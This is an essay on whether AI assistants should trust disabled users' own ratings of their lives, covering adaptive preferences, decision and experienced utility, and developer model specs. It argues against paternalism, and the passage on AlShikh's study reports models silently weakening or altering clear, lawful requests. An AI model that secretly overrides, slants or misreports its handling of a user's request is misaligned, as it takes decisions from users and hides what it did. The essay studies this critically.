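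In an interview with Peter Singer, published as *New Podcast Release*, Barnes says she regrets the word "mere", because a substantial disability is one of the most significant things in a person's life. She compares it to having children, which can be the best thing in one person's life and ruin another's. She grants that disability brings real losses and that it simply harms some people, as deafness harmed Beethoven. But she also mentions a deaf friend who likes to retreat from a noisy city into silence, and a blind woman who has never felt self-conscious about her looks.

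Other philosophers disagree with Barnes. Crawley quotes Tom Shakespeare's view that "disability makes it harder to have a good life", and *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* argues against the mere-difference view. Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo, who admire Barnes's book, point out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that becoming disabled is often hard at first, some conditions get steadily worse, and a few, such as infantile Tay-Sachs disease, involve great suffering. They conclude that a disabled person picked at random would probably be somewhat worse off even in a society without prejudice, though they think Barnes's neutral model can allow for this. Barnes says that the charge that disabled people's satisfaction reflects adaptive preferences assumes what it has to prove, namely that disability is bad. Campbell and Stramondo ask whether treating the satisfaction as untainted assumes the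 opposite.

The assistant can believe the woman without settling any of this. Barnes and her critics disagree about how life with a disability compares with life without one, while the woman has told the assistant how well her life is going now. If losing the use of her legs lowered her well-being from 9 to 8, the disability was bad for her, but her rating of 8 is still correct. She is choosing between two jobs, and she will use a wheelchair in both.

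### If the estimate were accurate

Objections based on outsiders' mistakes would not apply to an assistant that estimated everyone's welfare perfectly. Suppose it knew that a new job would leave a user's welfare at 7.8 and a quieter one would leave it at 8.2. Many people would still think it wrong for the assistant to understate the new job's attractions so that she turned it down. The argument from autonomy, classically made in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that she has to live with the decision and it is hers to make, even if somebody else would make it slightly better.

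*SIGMA* (2026) contains a model specification, the same kind of document as OpenAI's. It gives both sorts of reason in describing it as "both disrespectful and usually mistaken" to withhold help because a person supposedly cannot handle it. Even if the assistant's estimates were perfect, so that withholding help was never mistaken, it would still be disrespectful. Under the specification, the assistant should make risks clear and then respect the user's choice, but should not assist with genuinely harmful conduct.

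Disability law has moved the same way. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN's disability convention, interprets it as requiring a shift from substitute decision-making, where a guardian decides for a person, to supported decision-making, where others help the person decide. The committee still presses governments on this, and a collection of its recommendations from the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes one telling North Korea to abolish guardianship. The comparison to an AI assistant is loose, because an assistant can't sign or refuse contracts for someone as a guardian can. But it controls which facts the woman sees and how much its wording emphasizes them, and she may never notice that it has marked down her 8.

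The assistant can respect her autonomy and still tell her that it thinks the hours are too long, and why. She can weigh that or ignore it. Stock phrases don't reliably show whether the assistant has left the decision with her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants in practice, lists "you know your situation best" among replies that preserve the user's authority, but an assistant can easily add that line to slanted advice.

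### When the user is wrong

The hardest objection to taking people at their word is that they can be wrong about what is good for them. The woman may be wrong to count on a paid companion for her trips, and she may misjudge how she will feel in a year. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that overriding what users want undermines their autonomy, but that going along with it uncritically abandons a duty of care. It describes distressed users who compare themselves with others, blame something they lack, and want confirmation that getting it will help. If the woman had written "everyone I trained with is ahead of me, so this job will finally make me happy, won't it?", a plain yes would be a poor way to respect her.

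Those who would act on the user's word reply that the remedy is to inform the user rather than decide for her. A United Nations session described supported decision-making as helping people to get information in a form they can use, understand their options and choose for themselves. In this case, the assistant would suggest that she ask about the companion before she signs. It would ask what she expects the job to change, state any doubts plainly, and then write whichever letter she wants.

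Slack and Barclay apply a similar rule to a harder case, in which software infers from someone's phone or wearable device that they are becoming mentally ill and the person denies it. Clinicians may take the denial as another symptom, which leaves the patient no way to correct a mistake. The software could be wrong because the phone was lying on a table or its owner had a broken leg. Slack and Barclay cite a study of 63 people with schizophrenia in which such a system caught 89% of relapses and correctly predicted no relapse in 75% of other cases. If 10 patients in 100 were about to relapse, a system with those rates would flag about 9 of them and 22 or 23 of the other 90, so about seven in ten of the people it flagged would not be relapsing. Slack and Barclay accept that the software will sometimes be right and the patient wrong, but they conclude that its result should "at most trigger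 a conversation".

The reply is less convincing when somebody has to choose which information to give. An assistant that answers every question from a wheelchair user with a page of warnings about fatigue is still steering her, even if each warning is true. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant briefly explain any pushback in terms of goals the user has stated. Under that rule, it could raise fatigue if she had said she wanted to keep her evenings free, but not just because she uses a wheelchair.

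Information also cannot help someone who is unable to use it, for instance because of advanced dementia. For these decisions, the UN committee wants "the best interpretation of will and preferences" to replace judgements about a person's best interests. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, objects that the committee has said little about what this means, and that people sometimes read "best" as "true". An assistant helping a family with such a decision would have to work from what the person said and did in the past. Where that record was incomplete, the assistant might rely on an outsider's idea of what the person's life is like.

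## The case for acting on the user's estimated interests

When a person with advanced dementia cannot say what they want, somebody has to estimate what would be good for them. People who favour acting on users' estimated interests think an AI assistant often has reason to do the same for users who can speak for themselves. They can hold this view and still trust disabled people, because the estimate can be based on disabled people's own reports.

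The woman with the job offer has never had a job with monthly travel, but other wheelchair users have. In a hypothetical survey of several hundred of them, those who took such jobs rated their lives at 7.9 a year later, and those who turned them down at 7.4. These ratings come from wheelchair users rather than outsiders, and they concern the part of the decision she knows least about. They favour the job, though the people who accepted may have had better health or better employers, so the travel itself need not explain the difference. An assistant that had this survey would serve her poorly if it kept quiet because she had already said which way she leaned.

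### Where requests and choices fall short

Gabriel also uses King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, to warn against literal obedience. An assistant that understood what Midas meant would have spared him, but understanding what a user means does not prevent harm when the user intends it.

He thinks choices are no safer a guide. People choose things that hurt them because they do not foresee the result, are addicted, care far too little about their future, or want to hurt themselves. Some of their preferences are about how other people should live, and some are malicious. Past choices also reveal little about what a person would want in situations they have rarely faced, such as emergencies.

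Gabriel's remaining worry, adaptive preferences, bears most directly on disabled users, because a system that learned only from choices might act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". If a wheelchair user stopped applying for jobs in certain buildings because they had stairs, an assistant could easily conclude that the jobs did not interest him.

Gabriel finds interests more promising partly because he thinks people disagree about them less than one might expect. Most accounts of a good life include physical health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and researchers can collect evidence about all of these. Including physical health lowers many disabled people's scores from the start, whatever they think of their lives, so an assistant that simply added up the items could produce something like the low EQ-5D index scores. But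 autonomy is also on the list, so an assistant that takes the decision about the job away from the woman damages one of the interests it is trying to serve.

The difficulties Gabriel raises are mostly moral. Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong, and a society might gain from punishing an innocent person. He also asks whether the interests of animals and future generations count. These problems matter less when a user asks about her own job, where the assistant's difficulty is finding out what would serve her.

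### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists long avoided that problem by assuming that whatever people choose is best for them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted a measure that could show when it isn't. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's decision. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility".

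Writers often cite the gap as evidence that decision utility, which is inferred from people's choices, differs from experienced utility, which is how their lives feel to them. People who acted on the healthy participants' forecasts in the dialysis study would sacrifice a great deal to avoid dialysis. Their choices would imply that life on dialysis is terrible, although patients recorded a fairly pleasant one. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) gives two reasons for such errors. People underestimate adaptation, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, an error called the focusing illusion. A healthy person who thinks about dialysis pictures the needles and forgets about lunch, the grandchildren and the football. *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* (Dolan and Kahneman)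 argues that economists are therefore unlikely to learn much from decision utility about what different experiences are like.

A user who learned last week that she needs dialysis, and who writes "I couldn't live like that", is predicting what a life she has not yet lived would be like. The recorded moods of dialysis patients are better evidence about that life than her fear is, which supports estimating her interests.

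But people who live such lives also make choices that don't match their moods. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a time trade-off with people who had a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag. The median patient would give up 18 months out of ten years to have normal bowels, even though these patients' moods were similar to those of people without a colostomy. In research from the 1970s, many dialysis patients were willing to give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

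Some of this may be error too, since the dialysis patients overestimated how happy they would have been without kidney disease. But Loewenstein and Ubel have evidence that error is not the whole explanation. They and their colleagues asked people to think back over good and bad events and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. After this exercise, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg more highly. In a later experiment, which covered those two conditions as well as colostomy and chronic pain, the exercise did not significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid the condition. Apparently people could expect to be fairly happy with a disability and still want very much not to have it.

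Loewenstein and Ubel attribute this to people caring about the range of things they can do and the meaning of what they do, as well as their mood. An assistant that treated experienced utility as the whole of a user's interests might tell someone with a colostomy not to bother with surgery to reverse it, because their mood would soon be much the same either way. A health ministry that reasoned this way could stop paying to prevent spinal injuries. Loewenstein and Ubel therefore reject both kinds of utility as a complete measure of welfare and recommend a mixture that depends on the decision.

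### Contentment with too little

So far, every comparison has taken people's reports about their own lives at face value. Philosophers who worry about adaptive preferences trust such reports less. They usually start from Jon Elster's use of the fable of the fox and the grapes, which *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells. The fox cannot reach the grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. On accounts like Elster's, the fault is in how the fox's new preference formed. His preference changed without his noticing why, and it does not fit his other beliefs about fruit. If he had deliberately cultivated a taste for something sweeter that grew lower down, his new preference would not be adaptive.

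Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, cites a 1944 survey taken after the Great Bengal Famine, in which only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers. Yet the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illnesses. They had grown used to eating last and expecting little. A government that allocated doctors according to these answers would have favoured the men.

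Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think their conditions unhealthy. Nussbaum disagrees with Elster about what makes such a preference suspect. Most people give up a childhood dream of becoming the world's best opera singer without consciously deciding to, and nobody considers them deluded. For Nussbaum, a preference is suspect when people have come to accept lacking something everyone should have. An Indian organisation made educational videos to widen women's sense of their options, and she says nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide indoors all day.

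An assistant could use either account to discount the woman's rating of 8. Elster's would require it to know how she came to be satisfied, which it can't learn from a message about a job. Nussbaum's is much easier to apply because it requires only a list of what everyone should have, and an outsider who puts walking on that list can dismiss the satisfaction of every wheelchair user.

The women in Sen's and Nussbaum's examples were wrong about their health or their surroundings, which other people could check. A doctor could examine the widows and find malnutrition, and a laboratory could test the village's water. In the woman's case, however, the report is about how satisfied she is with her life, and no examination could show that she is really at 5.

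### Barnes, Khader and a fair charge

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference* and later in her book, replies that people who make this charge judge disabled people by a standard they apply to nobody else. In her example, reported in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, men cannot become pregnant, give birth or breastfeed, so their bodies deny them options that many women value highly. Yet nobody tells a man who says he is happy being male that he has merely adapted to his limits, because people don't think of being male as a misfortune. Many do think of blindness that way. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes claims that a diagnosis of adaptive preference is unjustified for most people who say they value being disabled, though she does not rule it out for every disabled person.

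Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, thinks the comparison with men proves less than Barnes hopes. A sceptic who believes that blindness is bad for people, but that being male is not, can make the charge against blind people and not against men without contradicting herself. Similarly, many people suspect that a hermit who says he neither wants nor misses company is missing something, though they would struggle to prove it to him.

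Marsh's reply to the sceptic, which seems stronger to me, is that everybody adapts. People fall ill, fail at things they care about and lose their parents, and most go on rating their lives highly. If adaptation is a reason to mark down the woman's 8, it is also a reason for the sceptic to mark down her own rating. An assistant that corrects for adaptation only when a user mentions a wheelchair is not applying a general theory of wellbeing.

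The philosopher Serene Khader wants to reserve the charge of adaptive preference for cases where it is fair. In *Adaptive Preferences*, she advises against defining these preferences as failures of autonomy, because that encourages people to discount whatever deprived people say. She defines them by their relation to wellbeing, allows for different cultures' ideas of a good life, and starts from the assumption that people generally want to flourish. Roughly, she counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for the person, and would probably change if the conditions or the person's information improved. She also warns against confusing adaptation with a sensible response to a bad situation. Some of Sen's widows, for example, may have gone hungry because they cared more about feeding their children or expected those children to support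 them later.

The woman with the job offer has earned her own living, is choosing between two decent jobs and has given no sign that better conditions would make her less satisfied with her life. Nothing in her message meets Khader's conditions. They more plausibly apply to a man who has lived in a residential home since childhood and says he doesn't mind that the staff decide when he gets up and whom he sees. He might well want a say in these things once he had tried having one. But he has adapted to how the staff treat him rather than to his disability, and a resident without a disability could do the same.

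Adaptive preferences therefore remain a reasonable concern about particular people in bad conditions, but not a reason to doubt what disabled people in general say about their lives. Stramondo (2021) likewise argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that the autonomy and wellbeing accounts of adaptive preferences would both reject blanket claims that disabled people's preferences are distorted.

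*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to someone's wellbeing from those that are a poor guide to what justice owes them. A widow who rationally feeds her children first still has a claim to medical care. Similarly, the woman's rating of 8 does not excuse her employer for booking hotels she cannot get into. The assistant can believe her rating and still tell her what she is entitled to, however well she manages without it.

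### What the estimate would be made of

An assistant that rejects disabled people's reports because of adaptation has to estimate their welfare from something else. The most plentiful substitute is outsiders' forecasts, which the better version of this view was meant to avoid. The assistant could use a list of objective goods, but someone has to decide what goes on it. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures can agree on a list. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that this risks circularity, because people's views count towards the agreement only if they are reliable, and on her account the views of a person who is content without an item on the list are unreliable.

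If the assistant accepts the reports, its estimate of how the woman's life is going should be close to 8, and it has nothing to correct.

A compromise would be to trust the reports but lower the ratings to allow for adaptation. If the assistant subtracted two points from every wheelchair user's rating, the 7.9 and 7.4 in the imagined survey would become 5.9 and 5.4, and the job with travel would still be half a point ahead. A uniform deduction doesn't affect any choice between two lives with the same disability. It matters only when the alternative is a life without the disability, or death, and underestimating a disabled person's life does the most harm in those decisions. To deduct more for some people than for others, the assistant would need evidence about each person's conditions, of the kind Khader asks for.

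Even if the assistant accepts the reports, an estimate can still be useful, because other people's reports might tell the woman what monthly travel would be like. The assistant would then have to adjust the average of those reports to fit her. Graham and Naci (2021) point out in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* that any score that combines separate parts of life depends on how much each part matters to the person. Poor social contact means a poor life only for someone who values company. Surroundings matter too, since blindness may restrict a person less in an accessible city than in the countryside. So the assistant would have to ask the woman how much she minds losing evenings at home and whether the stations on the route have working lifts. Much of a good estimate would therefore come from what she had told it.

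### Informing, weighting and overriding

An assistant that has an estimate can simply give it to the user. It would tell the woman what other wheelchair users reported after taking such jobs, how many of them there were and how closely their situations resembled hers. Loewenstein and Ubel similarly recommend that decision aids inform patients thoroughly and convincingly about how each outcome would affect their daily moods, then leave them free to choose on whatever grounds they like. If the estimate is wrong, the user can see where it came from and set it aside.

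The way people are informed can influence what they choose. Loewenstein and Ubel note that patients who read about a treatment's risks before its benefits choose differently from those who read about the benefits first, and that other patients' stories can distract from statistics, which are better evidence. Information also doesn't always help. In one of their examples, people choose between two operations for colon cancer, each of which cures 80% of patients without complications. After one operation, the other 20% die. After the other, 16% die and 4% survive with a complication, such as a colostomy or a wound that takes a year to heal. More than 90% of people say they would prefer each of the complications to death, yet most choose the operation with the higher death rate, and the researchers had little success in changing their minds.

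It seems feeble to just recite the percentages to a patient like that. An assistant could give the estimate weight in its advice, recommend the operation with fewer deaths, and explain, "You told me you would rather live with a colostomy than die." This is welfare-oriented advice that rests on the patient's own judgement. The assistant could also recommend the job to the woman, based on the survey and what she has said about her priorities. Weighting requires a better estimate than informing does, because the estimate has to fit her and not just the average respondent. Weighting is also easier to hide from her.

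Overriding her would mean refusing to write the acceptance letter or deliberately writing a weak one. That would be justified only if the assistant's estimate were more reliable than her judgement of her own life, and the harm it predicted were serious enough to outweigh her claim to decide. Half a point in a survey of strangers would fall far short of that, even if it counted against the job. Philosophers in Sen and Nussbaum's tradition would disregard some preferences when working out what a society owes its members, but according to *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, most of them accept that forcing people to live by the list would either backfire or violate their autonomy.

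Acting on a low estimate can also prevent anyone from finding out that it was wrong. Graham and Naci cite a study of 720 adults with traumatic brain injuries at six Canadian trauma centres, in which 70% of the deaths in intensive care were related to the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. In 65% of those cases, the withdrawal came within 72 hours of admission, which may be too early for some signs of recovery to appear. Nobody can now ask these patients how they would have rated their lives. Losing a job is far less serious, but if an assistant kept wheelchair users out of demanding work, nobody would hear from the ones who would have enjoyed it.

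An assistant has a stronger case for refusing a request in Gabriel's examples of addiction and self-harm, because the danger lies in what the user wants to do and the assistant would have the same reason to refuse a nondisabled user. An estimate of how wheelchair users generally fare does not entitle it to refuse to write a wheelchair user's acceptance letter if it would write the same letter for her colleague who walks to work.

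## The case for rules agreed with disabled people

We can tell that a career adviser who deliberately writes a client a weak letter has done the job badly without knowing how well the client's life is going. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI assistants should be held to standards of this kind, suited to the assistant's role and negotiated by the people it affects. An assistant would still learn what its users want, but satisfying their preferences would no longer be its ultimate aim, and neither would steering them towards the life it judges best.

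### Why preferences are the wrong target

People usually have reasons for their preferences, but a preference alone doesn't show them. The woman with the job offer may want the job because the work interests her or because she wants to prove a former boss wrong. She may also have no common scale for some of her values, such as interesting work and evenings with friends. A reward model, the part of a training system that scores answers by how much raters would probably like them, gives everything a number, so it treats a hard choice as one between nearly equal options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such scores for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, but do not think they can guide an assistant across the whole of someone's life.

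Acting on informed preferences helps when a user has a fact wrong, but less when they come to care about different things. A man paralysed last week might say he could not live like this, but in five years call his life good. Part of that change would be learning, and part might be a change in his values. When values change, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the later preferences are better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that serves only his present preferences may end up manipulating them, and one that averages his past, present and future preferences has to decide how much weight to give each.

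Other people influence preferences too, sometimes through oppressive norms. To tell harmful influences from harmless ones, an assistant needs a standard besides the preferences themselves.

On this account, developers already train assistants on such standards, although they describe the process as learning preferences. Raters who compare two replies are usually asked which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy more. Their ratings are evidence of what makes a reply good, but that evidence can be bad. A rater who has never used a wheelchair may sincerely judge that the reply with the warning about fatigue is more helpful.

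### What a good assistant would do about the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal of a good assistant as the standard for general-purpose assistants. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants, and it is slow to assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. It would ask the woman what had put her off the two jobs she refused earlier. It would also consider the values behind her immediate request, so if she had said that she never wants to miss choir practice again, it would point out that the trips fall on choir nights. If the choice was still hard, it would help her understand both jobs without pretending to know which was better.

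The assistant can do all this without deciding whether her life is really at 8 or 5. The standard also allows some recommendations, such as telling the colon cancer patient which operation fits their stated preference.

The assistant still has to make a smaller guess about the user's welfare when it chooses which facts to mention. Whoever writes the standard therefore has to decide what an assistant should bring up unasked.

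### Whose judgement sets the standard

Suppose a developer asks 100 people to score a draft rule: "Suggest a lighter workload to any user who mentions a wheelchair." Ninety have never used a wheelchair, find the rule considerate and give it +1. The other ten use wheelchairs, find it insulting and give it −5. If every score counts equally, the total is 90 − 50 = 40, and the developer adopts the rule. It would fail only if each wheelchair user's score counted more than 1.8 times as much as an outsider's.

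Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly warn that when some raters do not notice certain kinds of discrimination, counting all raters equally can be an epistemic injustice. They suggest choosing raters from among the people a harm would affect most, or, where disagreement is serious, letting the strongest objection decide. Their reasons are partly moral and partly practical, the practical one being that people who suffer a harm tend to know more about it. Outsiders' poor forecasts of life on dialysis or with a spinal injury support the practical reason.

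If the strongest objection decides, an anxious father who hates the idea of an assistant not warning his disabled daughter could block every rule that drops the warnings. The extra weight should go to the people who will live with the advice, however strongly others feel about it.

The broader theory is contractualist, meaning that rules get their authority from an agreement that is fair to everyone involved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the more demanding version, in which a developer must be able to justify a standard to each person it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The draft rule about workloads fails this test because a wheelchair user can reasonably object to career advice based on a guess about her stamina.

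*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-wrote, extends the argument to rules written in ordinary language. It argues that such rules don't explain what a value is or why it matters, which leaves the model to fill in the meaning. One of its examples is an AI moderator that bans members of minorities for using slurs they have reclaimed. The same moderator would presumably also ban a disabled writer who calls herself a "crip" with pride.

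Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record a person's values and the reasons for them in a structured form, and separate them from passing fads, addictions and social pressure. In one of their examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant establishes that the user cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. An assistant would similarly need to establish what a wheelchair user means by "independence". An outsider may take it to mean doing everything unaided, whereas she may mean earning her own money and choosing who helps her. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

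They also argue that a well-designed assistant is not enough if the institution around it has other goals. A company could agree an excellent rule with wheelchair users and then judge the assistant by how often people return to it. Renegotiating rules can also be slow, since regulation often takes years and AI products change much faster. A single consultation with disabled people would soon be out of date.

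### The rules developers have published

Developers have meanwhile written their own standards. In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

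Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes new text from OpenAI saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". According to that text, a model that obeys only the letter of an instruction, or seeks immediate approval, also falls short. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to new information, overlooked consequences or time to think, and to raise such points when appropriate. For example, a user might regret an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

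This is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of a good assistant, and it would rule out writing a deliberately weak acceptance letter. It also continues an older policy. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for "undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz reports that such red lines have not changed.

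Several of the rules still require a guess about the woman's welfare. The table combines the passages Mowshowitz quotes with the definitions of the five values from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| What OpenAI asks of the model | What it has to guess about the woman |
|---|---|
| Raise consequences the user may have overlooked | Whether, after ten years in a wheelchair, she has overlooked how tiring travel can be |
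| Account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions | How likely the job is to exhaust her, and how much that would matter to her |
| Attend to the circumstances of the people affected | Whether the wheelchair is a difficulty in this job or merely a fact about her |
| Follow relevant social and professional norms | Whether those norms contain low estimates of disabled people's lives, as many doctors' views do |
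| Use context to understand intentions and preferences | Whether the wheelchair has anything to do with her question |

The guidance on context carries a further risk. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should not overgeneralise from what it knows about a user or override the details of a request, which should help the woman. But the model should also use what it knows silently or naturally where possible. That is fine when it remembers that someone likes short answers. If it silently gives more cautious advice because she uses a wheelchair, though, she cannot see the assumption and so cannot correct it. A rule written with wheelchair users might reasonably make an exception and require the assistant to state any inference it draws from a disability.

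Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, whose emphasis on character and virtue Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. This emphasis leaves more to the model's judgement in each case, and good character does not correct a false belief. A kind adviser who thinks wheelchair users are usually exhausted will recommend the quieter job out of kindness. Explicit rules reduce this problem only where they specify how to handle the disputed fact, and none of the rules in the table does so.

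Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting an HR policy, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12.4%. The 13 models from developers other than Anthropic averaged 5.8%. These results show that an assistant can change a clear request without telling the user, though they do not show that any model discounts disabled people's accounts of their lives.

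AlShikh's standard for judging the models was that they should write what the user requested or keep suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. Under that standard, the woman would get the acceptance letter she asked for, with any doubts about the hours in a separate note. Developers can also look for the problem in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often the model undermines users' own judgement about beliefs, values or actions, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing.

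### Disabled people's part in the rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group of staff approves the final version. OpenAI also takes in public feedback through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs". The paper's description of contributors lists departments such as research, engineering, safety and legal, but does not mention disabled people. Some of the staff are presumably disabled, but employees who comment have no mandate to negotiate for other disabled people. Feedback is also weaker than agreement, because the company can ignore it.

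Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities put questions about disability to a conversational model and discussed its answers. Participants seldom found the answers blatantly offensive, but they objected to subtler stereotypes they knew from their own lives and the media, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others and the nondisabled person who comes to the rescue. They often blamed the training data, and recommended training on sources that treat disability positively and cover a wider range of disabled people.

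A rule against insults would have covered little of what these participants disliked. This is a practical reason to involve disabled people before a developer decides what counts as harm, since outsiders may not recognise which answers need a rule.

Worked examples would be a good place to start. The Spec includes short prompts, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply, usually for a case near the boundary of a rule. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and in the unacceptable reply the assistant first demands an ethical justification. Wheelchair users could write a similar pair about the job offer, in which the unacceptable reply begins with a paragraph about conserving energy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, but the job offer would be harder because the unacceptable reply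 sounds considerate.

### Agreement that repeats the mistake

Rules negotiated with disabled people could still repeat the majority's mistake. Outsiders might outnumber disabled people on the panel, though giving extra weight to the people affected would solve that. Disabled people might also approve a rule against "serious harm" that a model then applies with an outsider's idea of harm. Guarding against this calls for examples and for tests of the finished assistant, such as sending it the same message with and without a mention of a wheelchair. If disabled people can reject a rule after seeing how the model applies it, they can keep a misreading from becoming permanent.

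The theory is harder to defend where people have not reached an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could then follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to, which would save a great deal of negotiating. But somebody has to predict what wheelchair users, for example, would accept. If the developer or the model bases that prediction on outsiders' beliefs, it will repeat the outsiders' mistake. It would be safer to use hypothetical agreement only to fill small gaps in rules that disabled people have discussed.

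### Disagreement among disabled people

Disabled people do not all want the same thing from an assistant. A wheelchair user with an illness that causes fatigue may want a warning about long hours, while the woman with the job offer would find it tiresome. Someone with depression may want the assistant to question a statement like "I ruin everything". Deaf people disagree about cochlear implants. A panel drawn from confident, well-connected campaigners could also leave out people with intellectual disabilities or aphasia, as many of the surveys do.

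Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of everything that matters to them. Two people with locked-in syndrome, one who rates life at +3 and one at −4, could both want an assistant that asks instead of assuming. Where an AI system has little effect on anyone else, disagreement also matters little, because each person can choose their own settings and the person with fatigue can switch the warnings on.

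The Spec already has a suitable mechanism, since users can change some of its defaults only by saying so. By contrast, the model can set aside a "guideline" because of contextual cues or a user's history. A rule against inferring fatigue from a wheelchair would need to be one of those defaults. If it were a guideline, the model might treat the mention of a wheelchair as a reason to set it aside. The choice of default would still matter, since many people never change one and someone who became disabled last week may not know which setting they want.

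Personal settings cannot help when the user asks about somebody else. A manager may ask an assistant whether to offer a travelling job to a wheelchair user on the team, or a couple may ask what life is like with a condition found by a prenatal test. The disabled people affected by the answer are not in the conversation. These cases need a common rule. For instance, the assistant should report what people with the condition say about their lives alongside the medical facts, and should tell the manager to ask the employee. Barnes and her critics could both accept that rule while still disagreeing about whether disability is bad for people.

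## How much of the gap is the outsiders' mistake

An assistant that reports how disabled people rate their lives will often report numbers, and people can mean different things by the same number. If outsiders predict 4 and disabled people report 6.5, the outsiders may have pictured those lives as worse than they are. Or disabled people may now give 6.5 to a life they would once have rated 6, which is called scale recalibration. Peter Ubel and George Loewenstein have tested both explanations with colleagues. They conclude that both happen, but that recalibration cannot be the main cause of the gap.

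### What outsiders leave out

Outsiders whose predictions are too low may be making either of the two errors that Kahneman and Sugden described. One is the focusing illusion, which David Schkade and Kahneman had discussed in a 1998 article on whether living in California makes people happy. It leads outsiders to overestimate how much of a person's life the disability changes. The other is neglect of adaptation. A person may picture the first month after an injury quite accurately and then assume that the fifth year would feel the same.

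A researcher who suspects the focusing illusion can have people think through an ordinary day before they predict. Loewenstein and Ubel targeted neglect of adaptation by having people recall how their past feelings had faded, which raised their ratings of life with paraplegia. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) examined whether drawing attention to either error improves predictions. There is less evidence that the focusing illusion explains the gap, and Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make this explanation less plausible.

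A higher prediction after a prompt is weak evidence of an error, because people may just be giving the answer the researcher seems to want. The dialysis study by Riis and colleagues is better evidence, since it compared healthy people's forecasts with moods that patients had recorded. An unduly grim description of dialysis doesn't explain the low forecasts, because patients who read the description estimated an average mood of 0.63 for that life and 0.61 for their own typical week. The first shock of dialysis doesn't explain them either. The researchers told 42 of the 49 healthy participants to imagine that they had already been on dialysis for at least a year, and those 42 still forecast an average mood of −0.35, almost the same as the whole group's −0.38. Apparently, people can know that a year has passed without working out how that year would have affected them.

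Healthy people also underrated their own moods. The moods they recorded during the week averaged 0.83, but they later remembered the average as 0.60, while the patients correctly remembered theirs as 0.70. If healthy people underrate patients' moods by as much as their own, that would explain 0.23 of the 1.08-point gap between their forecast and the patients' records, or about a fifth. Riis and colleagues think this contributes to the gap, but they attribute most of it to healthy people not realising how good a dialysis patient's mood can be.

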